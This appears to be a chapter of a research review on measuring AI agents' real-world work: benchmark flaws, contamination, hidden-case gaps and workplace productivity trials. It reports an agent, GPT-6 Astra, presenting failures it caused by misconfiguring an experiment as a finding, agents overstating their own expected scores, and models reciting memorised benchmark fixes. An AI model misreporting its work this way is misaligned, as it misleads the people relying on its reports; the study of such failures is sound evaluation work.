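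METR doesn't conclude that the agents can't produce acceptable work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor normally revises a change after the maintainer comments on it. Better prompting might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human fixes. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents because a project would normally expect a contributor to write tests.

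The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24-point gap is not an estimate for current agents. METR found that acceptance by maintainers rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, which would mean the gap was widening. But when METR counted only models that led the field on release, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, well within the noise.

### Tests that fail good work and pass bad work

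OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an older benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons: faulty tests and contamination.

OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 could not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was that the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one problem, the agent had to make a diagram tool read the type labels in a program. The tests tried to load a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Other tests checked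 for things the problem didn't mention. In one case, the problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, and amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If no agent could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be around 84%. The record at the time was already 80.9%.

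Some models already knew details of the benchmark's problems or their fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem did not specify, and in its private reasoning the model recalled that a later release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's problems. Each could recite the original fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some of them. Because GPT-5 could see the answers during the questioning, OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much.

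Over-strict tests and memorized fixes reinforce each other. Such a test fails an engineer who writes good code without having seen the official fix, but passes a model that has memorized it.

METR's maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected acceptable work. This seems to clash with OpenAI's finding, but OpenAI was looking for defects in the tests, mostly on the hardest problems, while METR asked whether a particular piece of failed code was acceptable. An agent can write bad code for a problem that also has a bad test. With only 27 problems, the true rate could also be several times higher than METR's 4%.

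OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

The auditors first used an automatic filter to flag 286 suspicious tasks. Agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. In many of the broken tasks, correct work could fail because the tests required details missing from the instructions, or because the instructions were misleading about the correct behaviour. Other tests checked too little and let incomplete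 work pass. The engineers identified this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%.

The top score suggests that both kinds of error matter. If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that solves every sound task and nothing else scores 70%. The best agent scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It could have done that by submitting incomplete work, guessing an unstated requirement or remembering the original fix, and the score alone can't show which.

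The audit may also have missed some faults. The engineers saw only the tasks that the filter had flagged, and the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. Those records are useful for finding tests that are too strict, but tests that are too lenient produce few failures to examine.

### Cases the agent can see and cases it cannot

Benchmarks can also overstate an agent's ability even when every test is sound, if the agent can practise on the cases that decide its score. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They work at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to write tasks for AI models. Their benchmark has 26 engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database, designing an electric aircraft and rebuilding a machine part from drawings. An agent has 4 to 18 hours for each task.

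None of the tasks has a pass mark. The agent starts with a working solution and tries to improve it, and its score is

(result − starting solution) ÷ (ceiling − starting solution),

which the researchers limit to the range from 0 to 100%. The ceiling is an estimate of what current technology can achieve, so a score of 50% does not mean half of what a human engineer could do.

The agent can use some example cases while it works, and the benchmark scores its final solution on others it never sees. On 21 of the tasks, the researchers also graded the final solution on the visible cases by the same rule. The three strongest models compared this way averaged 64 on the visible cases and 48 on the hidden ones. Across all 14 models, the gap averaged 18 points. It falls to 12 without two tasks in which the visible data deliberately came from different machines or regions than the hidden data.

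Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the widest gap, 35 points. In one task, it wrote a program to turn technical drawings into three-dimensional parts. Its best attempt rebuilt two of the example parts perfectly. On hidden parts of the same types, it made the outline of a flange too large, scoring 0.14 out of 1, and replaced a leaning bracket with a short, straight block, scoring 0. If the benchmark had graded the agents on the visible cases, Argon would have ranked fifth instead of eighth. Outright failures were also common in software, where one attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden ones.

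An agent's own forecast may give too little warning to someone deciding whether to use its work. Cole and colleagues asked each model to read the log of its own run and forecast both scores. The forecasts put the gap at 5.5 points, less than a third of its actual size, and overestimated the hidden scores by 21 points on average. The ranges that the models gave as 80% likely to contain the hidden score contained it only 55% of the time.

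More checking did not help. The agents already tested their work a great deal, but only on the cases they had or similar ones. In one experiment, the researchers gave agents another hour on two finished tasks and told some of them to keep a change only if it did better on the visible cases. These agents were more cautious, handing in their work unchanged in 18% of runs, compared with 3% for agents given a neutral instruction, but they scored no better on the hidden cases.

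The visible scores were still useful for choosing between versions. Picking the attempt with the highest visible score out of eight captured about half of the improvement possible with a grader that always picked the best one. Except for Argon, the 14 models also ranked almost the same on visible and hidden cases. So a test that an agent can practise on may still show which of two agents is better, even if it greatly overestimates how well either will do on new cases.

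The agents were also bad at deciding when to stop. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14 points higher on the aircraft task when the researchers told it that it had eight hours instead of four, even though it finished most of those runs within four. It seems to have planned its work around the deadline rather than what the task required.

Overall scores on OWE-Bench are lower than they would be for typical engineering work because Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which a frontier agent got two thirds of the way to the ceiling. They kept 26 of the about 400 tasks that passed the automated checks. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest overall score, at 54.6%.

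### Which work goes into a benchmark

The choice of tasks can raise or lower a benchmark score. Benchmark builders who keep only the tasks that current agents find hard will report low scores. Tidy tasks with complete instructions produce high scores because they remove much of the difficulty of a job, which is finding out what somebody wants and where the relevant files are.

Benchmark builders also disagree about which occupations to include. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, covers 44 occupations from the industries that contribute most to the US economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, consider this a mistake. They make the same complaint about Agents' Last Exam, another broad benchmark. They argue that AI will affect some fields far more than others, and that many tasks already aren't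 worth the price of a top model. Their own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

That is a reasonable way to follow the most advanced models, but a town council can learn very little from it about how they would handle its own paperwork. Neither approach samples the jobs a buyer would hand over.

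The Remote Labor Index comes closest to sampling real paid jobs. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) lists typical examples, such as animating a set of earbuds from photographs, arranging a song for particular instruments, and showing how an apartment might look with different furnishings. The freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each project, and the clients paid about $600. Human judges compare the agent's files with what the freelancer delivered, and the agent passes if its work is at least as good.

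The index consists largely of design, video and audio work because judges must be able to assess the result by looking or listening, so it covers much less of remote work than its name suggests. Jones (2025) reported the first results in the Semafor article *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8%.

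Those first scores probably understated what the agents could do. The agents had one hour per project, on computers that lacked much of the relevant software. The organisers later extended the time limit and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%, so the original test conditions were not the main obstacle. Photoshop and some other standard design programs don't run on the test's Linux desktop, so agents had to use substitutes.

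APEX-Agents, also from Mercor, tests investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals in these fields invented its 480 tasks, which take an expert about two hours each. The agent works among many irrelevant files, including duplicates and half-finished projects for other clients. An AI judge checks its answer against a list of required facts. Brand and Burnham think the clutter makes the test more realistic. However, Mercor also used AI models to make the tasks harder, and it is unclear how far this took them from ordinary office work. The harness may also hold the agents back, because many of its 79 tools merely repackage standard programming tools that the models already know how to use.

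*ShellBench* covers the everyday, mostly unpaid jobs that people give to a personal assistant. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) grouped more than 10 million requests from users who had agreed to share them, and had developers build 100 tasks around the common types. An agent might have to check a bill, plan a trip or answer an email. Most tasks come with nearly 200 files, some of which are out of date or contain phishing messages. The agent passes only if it meets every requirement.

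Epoch AI tried to replace its own staff with AI models. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as a pass | Best reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | Human judges find the work at least as good as the freelancer's | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025); 4% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
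| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | An AI judge finds that the answer meets a rubric | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| ShellBench | 100 everyday tasks for a personal assistant | The work meets every correctness and safety requirement | 62.5% on average (GPT-6 Astra, November 2026); 66.4% at the highest effort (GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026) |
| Epoch's staff tasks | 11 tasks from a research organisation | The work meets everything expected of an employee | 65% of requirements met, but no task passed (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |

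The February figures predate several generations of models, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The percentages also can't be compared across rows, because an agent could meet 65% of the requirements on each of Epoch's tasks and still score zero under ShellBench's rule.

### How strict a pass rule should be

In one ShellBench task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for a group. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but an email shows it has a private booking that evening. Another has two branches, only one of which is close enough. The request also asks the agent to name the files that determined the budget and timing.

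Across all the models, agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed. Another 518 failed only because the agents did not name all the files. The pass rate was 26%, and it would have been 87% without that requirement.

Koc (2026) defends the strict rule in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, arguing that one missing item can decide whether work is ready to use. This is convincing for an expense claim, where an accountant needs the receipts, but most people planning a dinner would be happy with the right restaurant. The agents did fail to follow an instruction, but the 26% is a poor estimate of how often a user would have had to redo the job.

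The strict rule catches problems that a benchmark checking only the answer would miss. Of the 40,871 attempts that met every requirement for correctness, 11% broke a requirement for safety, for example by revealing private information in a reply. But "safety" is defined broadly here. In one task, agents failed 646 of 846 times because their plan for the day did not account for collecting a child from school. The task was simulated, and Koc and colleagues have no measure of how serious each failure would be.

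GPT-6.1 Sol, a model that came third in the ranking, also graded 90 of the 100 tasks. To check its grading, the researchers had people judge a sample of individual requirements without seeing the model's verdicts. People agreed with the model on 90% of the 278 requirements that had a clear human answer. They confirmed 186 of its 198 pass verdicts but only 64 of its 80 fail verdicts, and for safety requirements only 10 of 17 fail verdicts. Some of the 11% may therefore be false alarms.

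Small grading errors add up when an attempt must meet every requirement to pass. Suppose that 6% of the requirements the grader passes were not actually met, roughly the rate in the sample, and that a task has seven requirements. If the errors were independent, about 1 − 0.94⁷ = 35% of passing attempts would contain at least one mistake the grader missed. In practice, errors probably cluster in the harder tasks, which would make the share smaller. Errors in the other direction also add up, since a single false alarm is enough to fail a good attempt. Koc and colleagues did not compare human and model verdicts on whole tasks, so it is unknown whether the grader passes too many attempts overall or too few.

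GPT-6 Astra passed at least one of three attempts in 75% of cases and all three in 49%. The harness made less difference than in the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. Changing it typically moved a model's score by 8 points, while scores within one harness typically spanned 48 points from the worst model to the best. Among the five leading models, however, changing the harness moved scores by 10 points and the models spanned 8, so the harness may matter as much as the model to someone choosing between them.

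### An employer's standard

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the best agents met 65% of the requirements, and that every piece of work would have needed revision or been rejected outright if an employee had submitted it. Epoch's test is small, but the graders knew exactly what they needed because they would otherwise have done the work themselves.

One of the failures is worse than an average of 65% suggests. GPT-6 Astra was assigned to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, and it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who didn't inspect the setup could have drawn a false conclusion from an otherwise competent report. In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, despite having many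 examples of Epoch's graphic style.

The agents did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that call for judgement. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% does not mean an agent is 65% of the way to doing the job, because it may have met the easier requirements. For instance, it might suggest promising research directions without turning them into feasible experiments.

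Epoch, a small organisation, repeated its test of finished work in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short despite having the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many conventional benchmarks.

Task selection can also bias results against agents. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. If an evaluator removes each task as soon as agents master it, the remaining tasks will always look beyond the agents' reach. A fair account of how much of Epoch's work agents can do would have to include the chart.

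### What these tests leave out

The tests of professional work that Brand and Burnham reviewed give the agent one set of instructions and accept one submission. With a real client, a freelancer usually asks what the client meant, sends a draft, and revises it after the client has seen it. The tests can therefore fail an agent that would have done well after one clarifying question, and they don't penalize an agent that never asks any.

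The tasks are also isolated from the rest of a business. A lawyer who drafts a contract has to know what the firm promised the client last year, which partner insists on which clause and whether the deal is still worth doing. Benchmark builders remove names and confidential details, which can make the material simpler. Even APEX-Agents, with its cluttered folders, includes no colleagues to consult or company policy to follow. Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores on such tests would not show that agents could take over whole jobs. They expect people to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking the results.

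None of the pass rules measures how much work is left after the agent stops. A report with one wrong figure and a report that someone has to rewrite both count as failures, although the first may take only five minutes to correct. Even successful work takes time to check, as with the clerk's invoices. METR suggests timing how long people and agents each take to produce a change that a maintainer accepts, including review and revision.

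## What do measurements in real workplaces find?

The direct way to learn how much work an AI tool saves is to time people with and without it. Two well-known trials did this with programmers and got opposite results. The AI cut the time by more than half in one trial and added about a fifth in the other. The tools in both trials are now several generations old, so neither figure describes current agents, but the contrast shows how strongly the setting can affect the result. METR had trouble repeating the measurement with newer agents because many programmers no longer wanted to work without them.

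### Two trials with opposite results

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested GitHub Copilot, which at the time completed code as a programmer typed and was not an agent. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelancers and randomly assigned them to work with or without it. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript and could see the twelve tests the code had to pass. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

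The freelancers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and those without it took 161, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 21% to 89%, and the averages cover only the 35 people in each group who finished. The researchers did not measure code quality beyond the tests.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do in those projects, averaging two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a chat window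 and a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers measured the effect as

(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1,

and got +19%, with an interval from +2% to +39%. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the jobs that drew AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% corrects for this. Before the trial, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts who had read a description of the study predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

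| | Copilot trial, 2022 | METR trial, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | One toy program, the same for everyone | Real jobs in projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code |
| Knowledge of the code | None needed | Five years on the project, on average |
| End of the job | Twelve visible tests pass | The developer is satisfied and has made any changes a reviewer wants |
| Pay | More for finishing sooner | $150 an hour |
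| Tool | Code completion | Mainly chat and agents |

The newer and more capable tool had the worse result, so the difference must come largely from the setting. A freelancer writing a small web server has to look up the format of a valid reply, which a model can supply immediately. Becker and colleagues add that the model was probably trained on many similar programs. Someone with five years on a project has much less to look up, and the developers in METR's trial lost more time on the jobs they knew best. These developers said that the AI lacked the project's unwritten knowledge. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

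The standards for judging code also differed. A reviewer may still reject code that passes twelve tests, as METR's later study with project maintainers confirmed. Hourly pay gave METR's developers little reason to hurry, but they were paid that way whether or not they used AI, so it is unlikely to have turned a speedup into a slowdown.

An optional tool can slow people down if they don't realise it is doing so, and these developers believed it made them faster. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: over-optimism about the tool, the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, the AI's unreliability and its lack of background knowledge. They found evidence against six, including an unfamiliar editor and outdated models, and could not settle the other ten. They call this analysis speculative because the trial was too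 small to test the causes separately.

Critics of the headline result also often point to the small size of METR's trial. With 16 developers, one or two unusual ones can noticeably shift the average. The confidence interval almost reaches zero, and it accounts only for chance variation among these developers and projects, so a repeat with different ones could easily give a result outside it. However, several other ways of calculating the effect still showed a slowdown. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising, and say their result is compatible with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

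### Experiments inside large companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) covers a much larger group, 4,867 developers across three experiments. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave Copilot to a random selection of their developers before the rest, to decide whether to adopt it. The researchers counted pull requests, which are finished changes that a programmer submits for review.

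| Company | Period | Change in weekly pull requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 to April 2023 | +27.4% | 12.9 |
| Accenture | July to December 2023 | +17.9% | 18.7 |
| Electronics manufacturer | September to October 2023 | +54.0% | 42.6 |
| Combined | | +26.1% | 10.3 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the interval for the combined gain runs from about 6% to 46%. Only Microsoft's result is distinguishable from zero on its own. The estimates are imprecise despite the thousands of participants because developers' output varies enormously, most submit nothing in a typical week, and many didn't use the tool. Only 8.5% of the invited Microsoft developers signed up in the first two weeks, and across the companies 30% to 40% of developers never tried it.

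The 26% is therefore an estimate for people who took up Copilot because they had the chance to. In simplified form, the calculation is

effect on users = difference in output between the groups ÷ difference in their rates of use.

If a group invited to use a tool submits 10% more work than the others, and its rate of use is 40 percentage points higher, the effect on users is 10% ÷ 0.4 = 25%. A manager who offers the tool to everybody should expect a gain closer to 10%, at least until more people use it.

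The companies also ran the experiments for business reasons and cut some of them short. Microsoft ended its experiment early because developers in the comparison group were asking for Copilot. Accenture abandoned another experiment after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. The data from the abandoned experiment suggest a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including them lowers the combined gain to 21%.

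Becker and colleagues object to counting pull requests because a developer with AI may split the same work into more of them. Cui and colleagues reply that the usual size of a pull request changes little within one company. Their evidence on quality is mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers' approval rate rose by about 10%, but at Accenture the share of builds that compiled without errors fell by 17%.

In both Copilot studies, the less experienced programmers seemed to gain more. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites a study that found the same pattern in customer support. Staff with an AI assistant gained 14% to 15% on average and novices gained 34%, though the study did not randomly assign the tool. This pattern fits METR's poor result for veteran developers, who were highly experienced with their own code.

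These gains come from assistants that complete code or answer questions. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* describes every earlier study it reviews as a study of such tools. This slightly overstates the case, because METR's developers could use Cursor's agent. Still, it is a good reason not to apply the 26% figure to an agent that works alone for hours.

### METR's second trial

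METR began a new trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including the programming agents Claude Code and Codex. The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February and gave reasons not to trust them.

When AI was allowed, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. Bowley (2026) reports in *METR's developer productivity research* that people were nevertheless posting the first figure as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

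The new recruits' result also doesn't quite fit the usual explanation of the first trial. Their projects were more varied and included smaller and newer ones, where AI should help more if that explanation is right, but their estimated saving was smaller than the other group's. The intervals overlap so much that this difference could be chance.

METR's main concern is that the trial lost the people and tasks for which AI helps most.

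| Problem | What happened | Likely effect on the measured time saving |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | More developers declined to do half their work without AI | Too small |
| Withheld tasks | 30% to 50% of developers kept back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI | Too small |
| Lower pay | METR paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably led to more refusals and withheld tasks | Too small |
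| Abandoned tasks | Some developers were less likely to finish a task after drawing "no AI", and one finished none of them | Probably too small, if they dropped the slowest ones |
| Several agents at once | Developers did other work while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long each task took | Unclear |
| Uneven quality | The code, tests and documentation differed depending on whether AI was allowed | Unclear |
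| Changed tasks | Developers attempted more of the work that suits agents | Too large, as a measure of the value gained |

One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Leaving out even a few such tasks can greatly reduce the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has eight ordinary tasks that take 2 hours each by hand, on which AI saves 10% of the time, and two tasks that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 18.4 with it, a saving of 67%. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the measured saving will be 10%.

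When developers run several agents at once, their time records can make AI look slower or faster than it was, depending on what they count. If an agent runs for two hours while the developer also answers email, recording the full two hours makes the AI look slower, while recording only the minutes spent giving instructions may make it look faster. METR says only that these records are unreliable.

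METR believes its figures are likely a lower bound on the real speedup, and that developers probably gain more from AI than they did in early 2025. It also thinks refusals and withheld tasks affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI, and the trial provides very little evidence of how much they gain. Microsoft's experiment ended early because of a milder form of the same problem, which will grow as agents improve.

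### When AI changes what people work on

Even accurate timing leaves out part of the effect, because people with AI start doing different work. In a note in May, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and making four code changes, each of which takes an hour. If AI halves the time for a code change and the engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, the engineer produces four documents and eight code changes.

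There are three ways to express the gain:

- The old work, four documents and four changes, used to take 8 hours and would now take 6. Since 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33, the uplift is 33%.
- The new work, four documents and eight changes, takes 8 hours and would once have taken 12. Since 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5, the uplift is 50%.
- The uplift in value lies between the two, and depends on how useful the extra code changes are. If value is the square root of documents times changes, it rises from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.7, or by 41%.

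The three measures differ more as AI gets faster. If a code change that took five hours now takes one, the uplift is 67% on the old work, 124% in value and 200% on the new work. Employers care most about value, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI makes it easy. For example, an engineer might have an agent build an elaborate map of a project's unfinished jobs, which would take a week by hand. Counting this as a week saved overstates the benefit, because nobody would have spent a week making the map without AI.

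METR's ranking, which puts the uplift in value between the other measures, depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each task and dividing their time accordingly. But the developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI saved them time. If people make mistakes like that, the uplift in value could fall outside the range of the other measures.

### Estimates from transcripts and finished code

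Trials have become expensive, so METR also tried a cheaper method that needs no comparison group. METR collected 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own technical staff, who had used Claude Code in January 2026. The model GPT-5 read a shortened version of each one and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts of the work. METR then divided that by the time the person had actually spent:

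time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time with AI.

The factor ranged from about 1.5 for one member of staff to about 13 for another. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the seven became, partly because they cover only tasks on which people chose to use AI. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and at the usual speed for the other half is 2.5 times as productive overall. Many of the tasks were also optional. In a sample of eight finished changes, METR's staff counted three and a half that they would not have made without AI, which accounted for about 47% of the estimated time.

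The estimates also seem too high. METR compared 34 of them with estimates by its staff. The two typically differed by a factor of two or three, and the model's estimate was usually longer. The model tended to count a task as successful if the person left without complaining. Staff are also often faster at their own specialities than the general engineer on whom the model had to base its estimates.

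The measure of time spent with AI is also rough. METR divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. This method could miss ten minutes spent reading the agent's code, and it counted a five-second reply as ten minutes.

The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, and the others rarely ran more than one. METR suspects its trials understate what AI can do for people who work this way, because the trials measured one task at a time. But some of the extra work parallel agents do may be worth little.

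Epoch AI applied the same idea to finished code in OpenAI's public repository for Codex. Three AI models estimated how long each change would have taken without AI, and Epoch added up the hours for 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors finished work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI on 8% of their working days. The share was 2% a year earlier, based on only two of 101 days, and about 1% in the second half of 2025.

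Epoch also calls its result an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The three models ranked the changes by size in nearly the same order, but on a typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

### Counting output and asking people

Companies often count lines of code or pull requests instead, which doesn't require guessing what would have happened without AI. But these counts can rise even when work slows down. In METR's first trial, developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a job to take. They therefore wrote about 24% more lines per hour worked (1.47 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 1.24), which a manager counting lines would have seen as a gain.

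*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites a study by Demirer and colleagues in which the number of new applications rose across software marketplaces, but total use did not rise to match. Studies are hard to combine because they use different measures. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and counted 187 indicators of productivity or related outcomes. A typical study used five of them. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence does not support a simple answer for every context.

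The easiest method is to ask people directly. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked technical workers separately about speed and value, because answers about speed can include extra tasks that were not worth doing before. Respondents reported an uplift of around two times, but such impressions have been wrong in both directions. Developers in METR's study thought they had sped up when they had slowed down, while freelancers in the Copilot trial estimated a gain of 35%, well below the measured one. Freelancers in the comparison group, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration of Copilot, also guessed 35% on average, so using the tool had apparently taught the others little about how much time it saved.

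### From eight times the code to more research

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much more research this represents. The analysis is Kwa's own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

Code is only part of research, so Kwa starts from a standard economic model in which the two kinds of work multiply:

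research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is one half, and AI does nothing for the other work, eight times the code gives √8 ≈ 2.8 times the research.

This simple model assumes that code can partly replace other work, such as planning experiments. If code is a poor replacement, researchers with faster tools should move their time to other work. An eightfold rise in code then implies that AI sped up coding a great deal, and the time this frees also raises research output. If code is a good replacement, researchers should spend more time on it, and a smaller speedup is enough to explain the rise. The result hardly changes across a broad range of assumptions between these extremes, staying between 2.75 and 2.91.

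The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time spent coding, which Kwa sets at 50% after asking around. In the simple model, a 30% share gives 1.9 times as much research and a 70% share gives 4.3 times as much.

The other weak point is the assumption that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line in 2021. Kwa adjusts for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the result to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also make code longer for the same purpose. METR's first trial gives a central but very uncertain estimate of 1.83 times as long, which would reduce the true increase in code to about 4.4 times and the result to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also write code of little use because coding has become fun. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5, which could be too low if AI also helps with the rest of the job.

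In April 2026 Anthropic had estimated the speedup in its overall progress at well below a factor of two. Both estimates can be right, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa borrows a formula in which, if computing power stays the same, the overall speedup equals the researchers' uplift raised to the power of 0.55. An uplift of 2.8 then speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.8.

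### OpenAI's agents at OpenAI

OpenAI has measured its agents on the work its own researchers give them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. This setting is in several respects more realistic than any benchmark, because the tasks come from people who need the results and the agents work with the company's real code and experiments.

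OpenAI also controls every part of the measurement, and outsiders cannot inspect the tasks. The newsletter The Rundown AI pointed out that the success charts in an earlier OpenAI report, from September, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, such a chart shows a 50% success rate, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

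The average also depends on the mix of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports success rates of 79% for checking on training runs and 25% for writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. If staff gave the agents equal amounts of each, the average would be 52%. If four tasks in five were checks, it would be 68%, even if the agents had not improved. Monitoring had become a larger part of the agents' work by September, so some of the rise since March may come from the change in tasks. But researchers also tend to give better agents harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

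OpenAI had no comparison group working without agents, so its completion rate doesn't show how much the agents helped. The September report also counted tasks as successful when people had stepped in. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but available computing power had also grown so much that nobody can say how much of the increase came from the agents.

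Few other employers could reproduce this setting. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. That is an ordinary working budget for OpenAI, which runs the models on its own computers, but for a firm that pays list prices, the 46% figure is closer to a result from an optimised test.

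## Are people and agents given a fair comparison?

A claim that an AI agent has matched or beaten people compares the agent's score with theirs, and the evaluators set the conditions for both. They decide which people to test, what tools those people may use, how long they have, how much they earn and how to mark their work. In 2025, for example, Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system was four times as accurate as experienced doctors. The doctors were generalists working alone on unusually hard cases, and they weren't allowed to look anything up.

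### Microsoft's diagnostic system and 21 doctors

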